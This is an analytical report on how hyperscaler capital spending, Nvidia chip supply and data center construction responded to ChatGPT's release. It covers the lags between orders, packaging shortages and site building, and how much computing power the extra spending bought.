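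### Which event was the trigger?

At least three events besides ChatGPT's release could mark the start of the rise: the release of GPT-4, Nvidia's revenue forecast of May 2023, and the arrival in September 2024 of reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems in steps. The table shows the number of months from each event to three possible signs of a response. Capex totals are annual, so the last two columns count to January of the relevant year.

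| Event | Date | Start of Synergy's "GenAI period", July 2023 | First year of fast capex growth, 2024 | First year above the earlier path, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30 Nov 2022 | 7 | 13 | 25 |
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 3.5 | 9.5 | 21.5 |
| Nvidia's forecast | 24 May 2023 | 1 | 7 | 19 |
| First reasoning models | Sep 2024 | −14 | −8 | 3.5 |

The lag between an AI result and the spending it caused depends on which events in the table are compared. For example, the first year of fast capex growth began 13 months after ChatGPT's release and 7 months after Nvidia's forecast.

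Nvidia's forecast is the weakest of the early candidates because it mostly reflected orders that customers had already placed, and those orders must have had an earlier cause. The forecast may still have encouraged other buyers to order before supplies ran out. Nvidia's sales figures do not help much in choosing between ChatGPT and GPT-4. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on First Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results* gives data center revenue of $4.28 billion for February to April 2023, only 14% more than a year earlier. For the following quarter, Morningstar expected $7.6 billion, a year-on-year rise of 100%. Both launches came before that jump, and Nvidia records revenue when chips ship, not when customers decide to buy them.

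Reasoning models came too late to start the wave, but they could have helped sustain it, since the large excess over the earlier trend appeared only in 2026. ChatGPT is a good candidate for what changed the companies' direction, but it explains much less well how much they chose to spend four years later, after they had seen several generations of models and the revenue from them.

Microsoft's behavior in late 2024 shows that companies, even OpenAI's closest partner, kept making new investment decisions after ChatGPT's release. According to Platformonomics, Microsoft slowed construction, gave up leases on gigawatts of data center capacity and told investors that capex growth would slow, then reversed that guidance a quarter later. At the time, Microsoft and OpenAI were renegotiating their relationship.

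### Looking for a comparison group

Nobody has found a good comparison group for capex, but several imperfect ones are worth checking.

Microsoft got an early start through its partnership with OpenAI, so the other hyperscalers are a rough comparison for 2023. Excluding Microsoft's estimated capex from Vanguard's totals, spending by the others fell 14%. If Microsoft's had fallen by the same percentage, it would have spent about $25 billion instead of $41 billion, which suggests an effect of roughly $17 billion. The estimate mixes two sources whose coverage may differ. A more serious problem is that it measures the effect of being OpenAI's partner, and Microsoft had been preparing to invest another $10 billion before ChatGPT existed. The comparison is useless for 2024 because by then the other companies were responding too.

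Within Amazon, capex at AWS rose 81% in 2025, while Platformonomics' figures imply growth of about 26% in the rest of the company. The two parts share top management and borrowing costs, so interest rates are unlikely to explain the gap. But the rest of Amazon has its own investment cycles, so AI may not explain the whole gap either.

Nvidia's gaming business has similar problems as a comparison. In the February–April quarter of 2023, its revenue was down 38% from a year earlier while data center revenue was up 14%, but both had grown since the previous quarter, gaming by 22% and data centers by 18%. The gaming figures mainly reflect retailers running down their stocks and then restocking. Ordinary servers have the advantage that the same companies buy them, but AI spending can directly displace spending on them. If a company moves $1 billion from ordinary servers to AI chips, the gap between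 the two widens by $2 billion even though total spending doesn't change.

Stock prices offer a much cleaner test of a different question. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the work at each US-listed company generative AI could speed up. They used a language model to classify 19,265 job tasks by whether ChatGPT, or software built on it, could cut the time needed by at least half. They averaged the scores by occupation, then weighted the occupations by each company's staffing to score 2,518 companies. IBM ranked high, and Starbucks, Walmart and UPS ranked low.

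The authors sorted the companies into five groups by exposure and compared the returns of the most and least exposed groups from 30 November to 14 December 2022. After adjustment for market-wide movements, the most exposed group earned 0.44 percentage points more per day, or almost 5% over the two weeks. The gap was similar when the authors excluded technology companies or compared companies within the same industry. They found no significant gap just before or just after that period, and the gain did not reverse.

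This is good evidence that ChatGPT's release was news to investors. Because the window is so short, slow changes such as rising interest rates or the introduction of the H100 are unlikely explanations. It is little evidence about capex, however. The study compares companies that might save on labor with companies that can't, and we can't infer from a higher value for IBM how many chips Microsoft will order. The low-exposure group would also be a poor baseline for hyperscaler capex, because a restaurant chain's investment depends on different markets.

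The same method can't show whether ChatGPT or GPT-4 mattered more. The exposed companies had another run of unusually large gains in early March 2023, just before GPT-4's release. Eisfeldt and colleagues chose not to run a second event study because people already knew the model existed, so the news did not arrive on its release date.

Later releases also moved stock prices. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases of frontier models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, using weekly data on AI consumption from January 2024 to April 2026. Before each release, it sorts stocks by their estimated exposure to AI over the previous 13 weeks. The most exposed stocks outperformed the least exposed in the days around the releases. Investors evidently kept revising their expectations long after ChatGPT, and the people who set capex budgets could have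 done the same.

### Why no percentage is defensible

The causes probably amplified one another, so their shares of the rise do not add up to 100%. Suppose a better chip alone would have raised AI spending by 20%, a popular chatbot alone would also have raised it by 20%, and the two together raised it by 80%. Taking away the chatbot removes 60 of the 80 points, or 75% of the rise. Taking away the chip removes the same amount, so each is causally responsible for 75%, and the two shares total 150%.

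Another approach is to ask how much later the wave would have come without ChatGPT. Capex grew 1.72x a year from 2023 to 2026. If the companies would have followed the same curve after a delay, a longer delay would have meant lower spending in 2026. Actual spending that year was about $350 billion above its earlier path.

| Delay without ChatGPT | Capex in 2026 ($bn) | Reduction ($bn) | Share of the excess |
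|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months (GPT-4's release) | 663 | 114 | about a third |
| 6 months | 592 | 185 | about half |
| 12 months | 452 | 325 | over 90% |

GPT-4 was ready, and OpenAI was already considering a chat product, so a delay of a few months seems more plausible than a full year. But part of ChatGPT's effect came from its sudden popularity, which surprised even Microsoft, and we can't know whether a planned launch of GPT-4 would have set off the same rush. An extra two and a half months of delay would raise ChatGPT's share from a third to a half.

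## How long did each stage of the response take?

The first AI model trained on a cluster of about 100,000 H100s came out 27 months after ChatGPT. Companies placed large orders for chips within the first six months. It took most of the remaining time for anyone to get that many chips running at one site. Training and releasing the model then took less than half a year.

The cluster was Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, which Elon Musk's company xAI built to train its Grok models.

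| Step | Date | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia reports a surge of interest in AI | 22 Feb 2023 | 3 |
| First clear rise in Nvidia's AI chip shipments | Apr–Jun 2023 | 4 to 7 |
| Nvidia forecasts a 53% jump in quarterly revenue | 24 May 2023 | 6 |
| First year of fast capex growth begins | Jan 2024 | 13 |
| Reported waiting time for H100s falls to 3–4 months | Feb 2024 | 15 |
| Work on Colossus 1 begins | about May 2024 | 17 |
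| Colossus 1 reaches 100,000 H100s | 2 Sep 2024 | 21 |
| xAI releases Grok 3 | 17 Feb 2025 | 27 |

Counting from GPT-4's release instead would shorten every figure by 3.5 months. The capex date is approximate because the totals are annual, so growth may have returned some months earlier or later. The start date for work on Colossus 1 assumes that the reported 122 days of construction ended on 2 September. Epoch AI dates the launch of Colossus 1 to August 2024, but its table lists only 25,000 H100e running there on 11 August, so September is the better date for the full cluster.

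### Orders and the first shipments

Nvidia noticed the change in demand early, and on 22 February 2023 Jensen Huang told analysts that activity around the company's AI services had "gone through the roof", as Gordon (2023) reported in *Nvidia CEO says A.I. has hit an 'inflection point'*. But Nvidia forecast revenue of $6.5 billion for February to April, only 7% more than in the quarter before, according to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). Colette Kress said that some cloud companies had paused at the end of 2022 to rework their building plans, which left Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers below its expectations.

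Thirteen weeks later, NVIDIA (2023) issued its $11 billion forecast, so most of the large orders probably arrived between late February and late May, three to six months after ChatGPT's release. GPT-4 came out in the same period.

Nvidia's shipments also rose from about 92,000 H100e in the first quarter of 2023 to 212,000 in the second. These totals add up the chip types in Epoch AI's sales table. Much of the increase can't have been a response to ChatGPT, because chips take months to make. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies, the parts of the chip that do the arithmetic, leave the factory roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. If that estimate, made for 2025, also holds for 2023, the dies in chips shipped between April and June left the factory between about 10 December 2022 and 10 March 2023. Nvidia must have ordered many of them before ChatGPT's release, and all of them before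 GPT-4's.

So the first rise in shipments mostly came from new demand for supply that Nvidia had already arranged for the H100's launch. This fits Huang's account that the extra supply was for the second half of the year. Nvidia's inventories also fell by about $550 million between January and April, though that figure covers all its products, including gaming chips. Supply added in response to ChatGPT could hardly have increased shipments before the middle of 2023.

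Total capex rose later still, which is possible because AI chips can displace other purchases. On the July 2023 earnings call of TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, chairman Mark Liu said that AI processors did take money from ordinary data center processors while cloud companies' capex was fixed. He expected the companies to raise capex once generative AI brought in revenue (*Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2023).

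Server sales support Liu's explanation. The market research firm Omdia estimated in late 2023 that total server shipments would fall by 17% to 20% that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*. Companies could redirect an existing budget within months, but increasing the budget took about a year.

### What held up the chips in 2023

An H100 combines a logic die and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in one package. The HBM stores data and feeds it to the logic die quickly enough to keep it working. TSMC mounts the logic die and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between them. This advanced packaging process is called CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate.

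Packaging was the main limit in 2023. On the July call, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said the company could make enough logic dies but could not meet all of its customers' demand for CoWoS. He expected the shortage to ease toward the end of 2024. In September, Liu said packaging was the problem and the shortage would last about a year and a half, as Shilov (2023) reported in *TSMC*. TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023) reports that Liu said demand for CoWoS had suddenly tripled.

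TSMC's accounts support what Wei said about logic dies, though the company had a reason to play down problems in its main business. It expected revenue to fall by about 10% in 2023 and blamed lower profit margins partly on underused factories. AI processors brought in only about 6% of its revenue. With idle production lines and weak demand from phone and computer makers, TSMC could easily have made more AI dies.

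TSMC's managers were also unsure how long the AI orders would last. Liu warned against extrapolating from a "short-term frenzy", and that July the company said its 2023 capital spending would be near the bottom of its planned range of $32 billion to $36 billion. But it planned to double its CoWoS packaging capacity in 2024.

The expansion went faster than planned. Analysts' estimates collected by Epoch AI put capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. At the midpoints of these ranges, capacity grew about 2.6x in 2024 and 1.9x in 2025. Morgan Stanley's annual figures, which Alderson reproduces in *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?*, rise more steeply, from 117,000 wafers in 2023 to 370,000 in 2024.

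### How long buyers waited

Reported waiting times for H100s fell sharply within a year. In 2023 Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis told Fierce Electronics that Nvidia's products had a one-year lead time, and Omdia put the wait for servers containing the chips at up to 52 weeks. By February 2024, the bank UBS estimated that the wait had fallen from 8–11 months to 3–4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wait times for Nvidia's AI GPUs ease to three to four months*. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's H100 AI Chip No Longer Out of Reach* (2024) reported that some customers had begun reselling chips they had bought in bulk. Later that year the wait was 8 to 12 weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop*.

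Subtracting the sixteen weeks needed to make a chip from these waits gives a rough estimate of the time spent queuing. A buyer who waited 8 to 11 months in 2023 probably spent four to seven of them in the queue. A wait of 8 to 12 weeks is shorter than production, so Nvidia was by then making chips before it had buyers for them, or at least before those buyers' orders were due.

Waits fell well before the packaging shortage ended. This can happen because a customer's wait depends on how fast chips ship as well as on the size of the backlog. For example, if 900,000 chips are on order and 100,000 ship each month, a new customer waits nine months. If shipments triple and the backlog stays the same, the wait falls to three months, even if the packaging lines are still running at full capacity. Nvidia's H100 sales nearly tripled between the second and fourth quarters of 2023.

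The longest waits also did not apply to everyone, so quoted waiting times overstate the delay for the companies most likely to train a frontier model. Omdia estimated that Meta and Microsoft had each bought as many as 150,000 H100s, and that Google, Amazon, Oracle and China's Tencent had bought about 50,000 each. Server makers such as Dell and Lenovo could not get enough to fill their orders.

### From packaging to memory

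By 2025 the supply limit had moved to packaging and memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that year, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. AI chip designers can get more logic dies by outbidding other buyers, such as phone makers, but they already use nearly all the packaging and memory, so getting more of those mostly requires new production lines.

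These shares alone don't prove that packaging and memory limited output. Manufacturers produce both almost entirely for AI chips, so AI companies would take a large share even if supply were plentiful. Evidence from the suppliers is stronger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three makers of HBM (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) had effectively sold out, and that customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

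The same analysis dates the tightest period for packaging to late 2024 and early 2025, close to what Liu had predicted in September 2023. Its data begin in 2024, so the evidence for 2023 is mainly TSMC's statements. Memory became the main limit during 2025 as newer chips needed much more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its H200. The four companies spent roughly $30 billion more on chip components in 2025 than in 2024, and about $20 billion of that increase went to memory. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and logic dies to become harder to get.

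Adding capacity to relieve these shortages takes longer than filling an order. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a major upgrade to an existing chip factory takes about two years, partly because the machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and a new leading-edge factory takes four to five years. In 2023 the AI industry avoided most of that delay because TSMC already had spare logic capacity and packaging lines are quicker to add.

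### Building a site with power

A gigawatt-scale data center takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate. One gigawatt could supply roughly a million American homes. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show land clearing or construction to when the site's total power reaches 1 GW. Where the date of first operation isn't known, it assumes fitting out a building takes 150 days after the roof is finished.

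That estimate leaves out the work a company does before construction, such as choosing land, getting permits and securing electricity. It also covers more than a first training run needs, since large sites open in stages. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic, had no working capacity on 10 May 2025, about 300,000 H100e by 23 June and 690,000 by March 2026.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives construction times of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of building to 1 GW, though some were projections. The shortest was xAI's 12-month target for its second site, Colossus 2. Epoch AI once expected Meta's Hyperion site to open in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project began, but now expects it to have 3.7 million H100e by January 2028.

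Electricity is partly why construction takes so long. American power plants of 100 to 1,000 megawatts have historically taken two to six years to build, so a site that needs its own large plant may wait longer for power than for the building. National power supply is less of a problem. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the needs of US AI data centers at 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, and the top of that range is about 5% of the country's average generating capacity. But the power has to be available at particular sites, which limits where companies can build.

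Colossus 1 took 122 days, while Epoch AI considers two years typical for a project of its size. xAI saved much of that time by moving into a former Electrolux factory of 785,000 square feet, which already had a heavy concrete floor, loading bays and industrial zoning. On an empty site, most of the first year goes to leveling the ground, laying foundations and putting up the structure, according to Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investor's newsletter. If that is right, reusing the factory accounts for somewhat less than a year of the 20-month difference, and the rest came from working faster or finding power sooner than usual.

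Colossus 1 was also much smaller than the sites behind the 2.1-year estimate, needing only about 300 megawatts even after xAI expanded it. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because xAI built its next site quickly too. Epoch AI's records for Colossus 2 begin on 28 February 2025 with nothing running, and show 280,000 H100e less than eight months later.

Shorter chip delivery times also helped. In the spring of 2024, H100s took two to four months to deliver, so chips ordered at the start of construction could arrive by the time the building was ready. A year earlier, a buyer without priority would have finished the same building in four months and then waited several more for chips.

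### The record for a single site

The computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year. Here are some of the record holders in Epoch AI's data, with the latest figure from its November 2026 update.

| Date | Largest site | Capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 |
| Sep 2024 | xAI, Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
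| Feb 2025 | xAI, Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| Jun 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| Dec 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta, Prometheus | 760,000 |
| Nov 2026 | xAI, Colossus 2 | 1,500,000 |

Colossus 1 was only 25% larger than a site Google was already running, though it gets most of the attention. In the 26 months after it opened, the largest site's capacity grew fifteenfold, doubling every 6.7 months, which kept it on trend.

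More efficient chips account for part of this growth. The record for electrical power at one site has doubled only every ten months, or about 2.3x a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 shows that computing per unit of power grew about 1.4x a year. This matters for construction times because a company can replace old chips with better ones at a site that already has electricity.

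The series starts too late to show whether ChatGPT changed the trend, but GPT-4 offers a rough comparison with earlier years. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites SemiAnalysis's analysis of leaked data, which suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s, or about 7,900 H100e, for 90 to 100 days. Training ended in August 2022, so the cluster must have been running by about May. Colossus 1 opened 28 months after that and was almost 13 times as large in H100e, which is a doubling every seven and a half months.

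The largest clusters grew at nearly the same rate before Colossus 1 as afterwards, which suggests that their growth did not speed up much after ChatGPT. But two data points are too few to be sure. If another company had a larger site than OpenAI's in 2022, growth before Colossus 1 was slower and sped up more afterwards.

Announced projects suggest slower growth ahead. Hyperion, the largest site in Epoch AI's projections, would raise the record about 2.5-fold in the 14 months to January 2028. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would rise fourfold over that period, to 6 million H100e. But Epoch AI can only project sites it knows about, and a company that builds as fast as xAI could still start one in 2027 and beat Hyperion.

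### Training and release

A cluster of 100,000 H100s, running at 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilization, performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. At that rate, a run with ten times GPT-4's training compute would take 58 days. Preparing the run, post-training and testing take additional time. Grok 3 came out five and a half months after Colossus 1 reached its full initial size. That is close to the estimate of Alderson, a software developer, who guesses that it takes six months or more to go from installed chips to a trained model.

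OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after it finished training the model, so release dates can make the training stage look longer than it was. But xAI may have begun work on Grok 3 with the first 25,000 chips in August, which would make that model's training stage longer than it looks.

OpenAI released a large new model, GPT-4.5, in the same month as Grok 3, so the 27-month figure probably doesn't depend on one unusually fast company. In 2025 Josh You told Transformer that he did not expect the next big step, another pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP (about 50 times GPT-4's total), until 2027.

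### Which stage took longest

Building sites with power was usually the longest stage.

| Stage | Usual time | Shortest case |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to spend | 3–6 months for chip orders, about a year for total capex | |
| Getting chips | 8–11 months in 2023, 2–4 months in 2024 | |
| Building a site with power | 1–2 years, or 2.1 years to reach 1 GW | 4 months (Colossus 1) |
| Training and release | about 6 months | 5.5 months (Grok 3) |

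Companies can order chips while they build. If the chip wait falls entirely within the construction time, the first new model takes 28 months, with 4.5 months before the chip order, 18 months of construction and 5.5 months of training. That is one month more than Grok 3 took. Since construction takes one to two years, the range is 22 to 34 months. If the stages had followed one another, the 9.5-month wait for chips would have brought the total to about 37 months.

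The match with Grok 3 is partly luck, because xAI did not follow that schedule. It started work on its site 17 months after ChatGPT and finished four months later. Musk founded xAI only in 2023, and the company tried to rent a cluster from Oracle before deciding to build its own. A company that already had money, a site and chips could have reached 100,000 H100s sooner.

Meta and Microsoft came closest to having all three. Omdia estimates that by late 2023 each had bought enough H100s for a cluster the size of Colossus 1, but neither is known to have run 100,000 of them at one site before xAI did. Meta trained Llama 3, its main language model of 2024, on roughly 20,000 of its own chips. This is fairly strong evidence that sites mattered more than chip supply for the richest buyers. It isn't conclusive, because Meta wanted many of its chips for recommending videos and Microsoft had customers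 to serve, so both might have spread their chips across several sites even if a larger one had been available.

### Time to build in other industries

Economists have long studied this kind of delay, which they call "time to build". Thomas Mayer's survey of American companies, *Plant and Equipment Lead Times* (1960), found that projects took an average of 21 months from the decision to invest to completion, with larger projects weighted more heavily. Petya Koeva's *The Facts About Time-to-Build* (2000) put the construction time for new plants at around two years in most industries. A gigawatt data center, at 2.1 years, therefore takes about as long to build as an ordinary factory, though it costs far more than most.

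Colossus 1 also opened 21 months after ChatGPT. That equals Mayer's average, but Mayer counts from a company's decision to invest, and xAI made that decision more than a year after ChatGPT. From the start of work to its opening, Colossus 1 took less than a fifth of Mayer's average.

Planning adds time that Epoch AI's estimate doesn't include. David Glancy, Robert Kurtzman and Lara Loewenstein found in *On Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags* (2022) that American commercial building projects spend about a year and a half in planning, and that developers abandon roughly 40% of them at that stage. If a data center needed as much planning as the average project, going from first plans to a gigawatt would take about 3.6 years. Large cloud companies can save some of that time because they often secure land and permits in advance. The abandonment rate is also a reason to discount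 lists of announced sites, especially sites where construction hasn't begun.

Time to build affects how soon capex turns into computing power. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1982), a founding paper of modern business cycle research, assumed that a project takes four quarters, with its cost spread evenly across them. If a company spread its spending evenly over a two-year project instead, the average dollar would be spent a year before the site opened. The gap is shorter for data centers because chips and other equipment make up most of the cost and arrive near the end.

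## How much computing power did the extra money buy?

By 2025 Nvidia was selling roughly twice as much computing power as it would have if its growth had continued at the pre-ChatGPT rate, and most of the gain came in 2023. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. The rate before ChatGPT was probably 2.3x to 2.5x a year, so 2023 looks more like a one-time jump than a lasting change in the growth rate. Chip supply rose above its earlier trend about two years before total capex did.

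### How to count chips from revenue

Nvidia doesn't publish how many chips it sells each quarter, so Epoch AI infers the number from revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware, splits it among chip types using executives' remarks on earnings calls, and divides each chip's revenue by an estimated price. For example, if Nvidia earned $10 billion from H100s in one quarter of 2023, at $30,000 each, it sold about 333,000 chips. Epoch AI's price range for that year, $27,000 to $35,000, gives between 286,000 and 370,000 chips.

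The revenue figures are reliable for recent years but less so for 2022, when Nvidia did not report computing and networking revenue separately. Epoch AI assumes that computing made up 75% of data center revenue that year. Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month after calendar quarters, and Epoch AI spreads each quarter's revenue evenly over its months. This smooths out sudden changes a little and could shift the apparent date of a break by a month or two.

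One good check on the results is Jensen Huang's statement that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15% too low. Errors of that size couldn't make ordinary growth look like sixfold growth. But Huang's numbers don't cover the A100, the main chip of 2022, so they are little help in checking the starting point.

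Estimates for other chipmakers are rougher. Google gets its TPU chips through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's payments to Broadcom and divides them by the production cost of a TPU plus Broadcom's margin. For Amazon, Epoch AI initially estimated 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, but Amazon then disclosed that it had 1.4 million. Errors like this have a limited effect on the world total because Nvidia accounts for over 60% of it.

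### One year of Nvidia sales

The next table uses Epoch AI's quarterly data to compare Nvidia's chip totals in the quarter of ChatGPT's launch with those in the same quarter a year later. The A800 and H800 are versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market.

| | Q4 2022 | Q4 2023 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 chips | 141,000 | 24,000 | |
| H100 and H800 chips | 32,000 | 442,000 | |
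| All chips | 174,000 | 466,000 | 2.7x |
| Average H100e per chip | 0.44 | 0.96 | 2.2x |
| Computing power (H100e) | 77,000 | 450,000 | 5.8x |
| Estimated spending | $2.5bn | $11.4bn | 4.6x |
| H100e per $1 million | 31 | 39 | 1.3x |

Nvidia sold 2.7 times as many chips, and the average chip was 2.2 times as powerful because customers had moved to the H100. Together, these account for the 5.8x growth in computing power. But the H100 cost about twice as much as the A100, so most of the growth, about 86% on a logarithmic scale, came from higher spending.

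Computing power per dollar improved so little because even a complete switch from A100s to H100s would have raised it by only about 1.5x, and H100s already made up a third of spending in late 2022. At the prices used in the table, an A100 costs $12,000 and does about 0.32 times the work of an H100, which works out to $38,000 per H100e, compared with $25,000 for an H100.

Using the same prices for both quarters is a weakness, because prices may have changed during that year's severe shortage. The $25,000 figure matches the three-year average implied by Huang's statement that Nvidia had earned $100 billion from 4 million Hopper chips. Epoch AI's range for 2023 is higher. At $30,000 per H100, spending would have grown 5.1x and computing power per dollar only 1.15x.

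The chip counts are revenue divided by prices that Epoch AI assumed, so any estimate of computing power per dollar mostly reflects those prices. If buyers paid $35,000 per chip in late 2023, Nvidia sold fewer chips than the table shows. Nvidia's reported revenue is a more reliable measure of spending. Its AI computing revenue rose 3.4x, from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $38.9 billion in the next. Over roughly the same two years, the estimated computing power it sold rose 4.2x, which implies about 1.2x as much computing power per dollar.

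The 5.8x growth estimate falls to 3.9x if we take the top of every range for late 2022 and the bottom of every range for late 2023, and rises to 8.7x if we do the opposite. Both figures are well above the earlier rate.

The starting point is a bigger concern, because 2022 was a weak year. Nvidia sold about 71,000 H100e in the second quarter, 74,000 in the third and 77,000 in the fourth, while estimated spending fell by 8%. Some of the growth in 2023 was therefore recovery from a slump, including orders from the cloud companies that had paused in late 2022. From the second quarter of 2022 to the end of 2023, Nvidia's sales of computing power grew 3.4x a year.

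Google's TPU purchases help separate the effect of surging demand from that of the H100's arrival. From late 2022 to late 2023, the computing power Google bought in TPUs rose about fourfold, and its spending on them rose about 2.4x. Epoch AI's TPU data for late 2022 cover only November and December, so these figures scale them up to a full quarter. Demand was evidently growing for chips other than Nvidia's too, though spending on Nvidia's chips grew almost twice as much.

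### How much went into higher prices

When demand jumps and factories can't keep up, some of the extra money goes to higher prices instead of more chips. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, gives a rough idea of how much. Nvidia reported a margin of 65.4% for the quarter ending January 2022. The margin fell to 53.6% that October and recovered to 63.3% by January 2023. A year later Nvidia reported 76.0%, and the next quarter 78.4% (Nvidia's release of May 2024).

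To see what this means for buyers, convert the margin into a markup:

> Price ÷ production cost = 1 / (1 − gross margin)

At a margin of 65.4%, customers pay 2.9 times what the product costs to make. At 76.0%, they pay 4.2 times the cost, which is 44% more. If the whole increase came from higher prices for identical chips, customers could have bought 44% more chips for the same money at the old margin.

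The true price effect was probably smaller. The margin covers the whole company, and Nvidia's sales shifted heavily from gaming toward data centers over that year. Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* attributes the margin's rise to data center growth, led by the Hopper chips, and to cheaper components. For the full year, it also cites write-downs of unsold stock that were smaller relative to revenue. All of these could raise the margin without Nvidia raising the price of any chip. But when a new chip launches at a higher markup, more of what customers spend goes to Nvidia's profit, even if that chip's price never changes.

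From the quarter ending January 2023 to the quarter ending January 2024, Nvidia's revenue rose by $16.1 billion and its production costs rose by about $3.1 billion. Gross profit therefore made up 81 cents of each extra dollar of revenue, compared with 63 cents at the old margin.

Prices for the H100 itself suggest a modest premium for scarcity. The middle of Epoch AI's range falls from about $31,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, so buyers in 2023 paid perhaps 20% more than they did once supply was plentiful. Some of that gap is there because prices normally fall as a product ages. The evidence for 2023 is thin, and the research firm SemiAnalysis put the price at only $24,000 in May 2023 for chips sold in sets of eight.

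In 2023, excess demand mostly led to longer waits rather than higher prices. A 20% premium is small for a product with a waiting time of 8 to 11 months, and Nvidia could presumably have charged much more. Resale prices for the H800 in China ranged from $35,000 to $69,000, though Epoch AI doubts that the top of that range was typical.

### Better chips came later

Performance per dollar has grown by an average of 49% a year since 2023 (with a 90% range of 36% to 66%), and most of that gain came after mid-2024. Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by inflation-adjusted spending on them. This ratio grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then nearly doubled each year as customers moved to Blackwell. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those from 2024.

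Customers got more computing power for their money because the new generation of chips was so much faster, not because Nvidia accepted a lower margin. A B200, the first widely sold Blackwell chip, costs about $37,000 and has the computing power of 2.5 H100s, which works out to less than $15,000 per H100e. Nvidia's gross margin was still 75.0% in the quarter ending January 2026.

The same data allow a comparison of how much money and better chips each contributed.

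| Period | Spending | Performance per dollar | Computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 to Q4 2023 | 4.1x | 0.98x | 4.0x |
| Q1 2024 to Q4 2025 | 2.7x | 2.5x | 6.6x |

The second period starts in the first quarter of 2024 because the data first include AMD, Amazon and Huawei in that quarter. The first period covers three quarters and the second covers seven, so the totals in the two rows aren't directly comparable.

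During 2023, all of the growth in computing power came from spending. Performance per dollar fell slightly because Google's TPUs made up a shrinking share of purchases, and they cost Google far less per unit of performance than Nvidia's chips cost their buyers. After that, spending and better chips contributed nearly equally, at about 1.76x and 1.67x a year respectively.

These results differ somewhat from the Nvidia table, in which computing power per dollar rose 1.3x. That table starts a quarter earlier, when the A100 still dominated, and uses an H100 price of $25,000 throughout, while the broader data use $30,000 for 2023.

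### A level jump or a slope break?

The best evidence on earlier growth is another Epoch AI estimate, that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips has grown 2.3x a year since 2019 (range 2.2x to 2.5x). Under steady exponential growth, the computing power sold each year grows at the same rate as the installed total.

The 2.3x figure is a flawed baseline because the fitted line includes two years after ChatGPT, through the end of 2024. Epoch AI's quarterly figures from the end of 2019 to the end of 2022 give about 2.5x a year. The next table uses both rates. It starts from the second quarter of 2022, the first full quarter in the sales data, to avoid treating the slump late that year as normal.

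| Quarter | Nvidia sales (H100e) | Path at 2.3x a year | Actual ÷ path | Path at 2.5x a year | Actual ÷ path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 71,000 | 71,000 | 1.0 | 71,000 | 1.0 |
| Q4 2022 | 77,000 | 108,000 | 0.7 | 113,000 | 0.7 |
| Q4 2023 | 450,000 | 249,000 | 1.8 | 282,000 | 1.6 |
| Q4 2024 | 1,238,000 | 573,000 | 2.2 | 705,000 | 1.8 |
| Q3 2025 | 2,373,000 | 1,069,000 | 2.2 | 1,402,000 | 1.7 |

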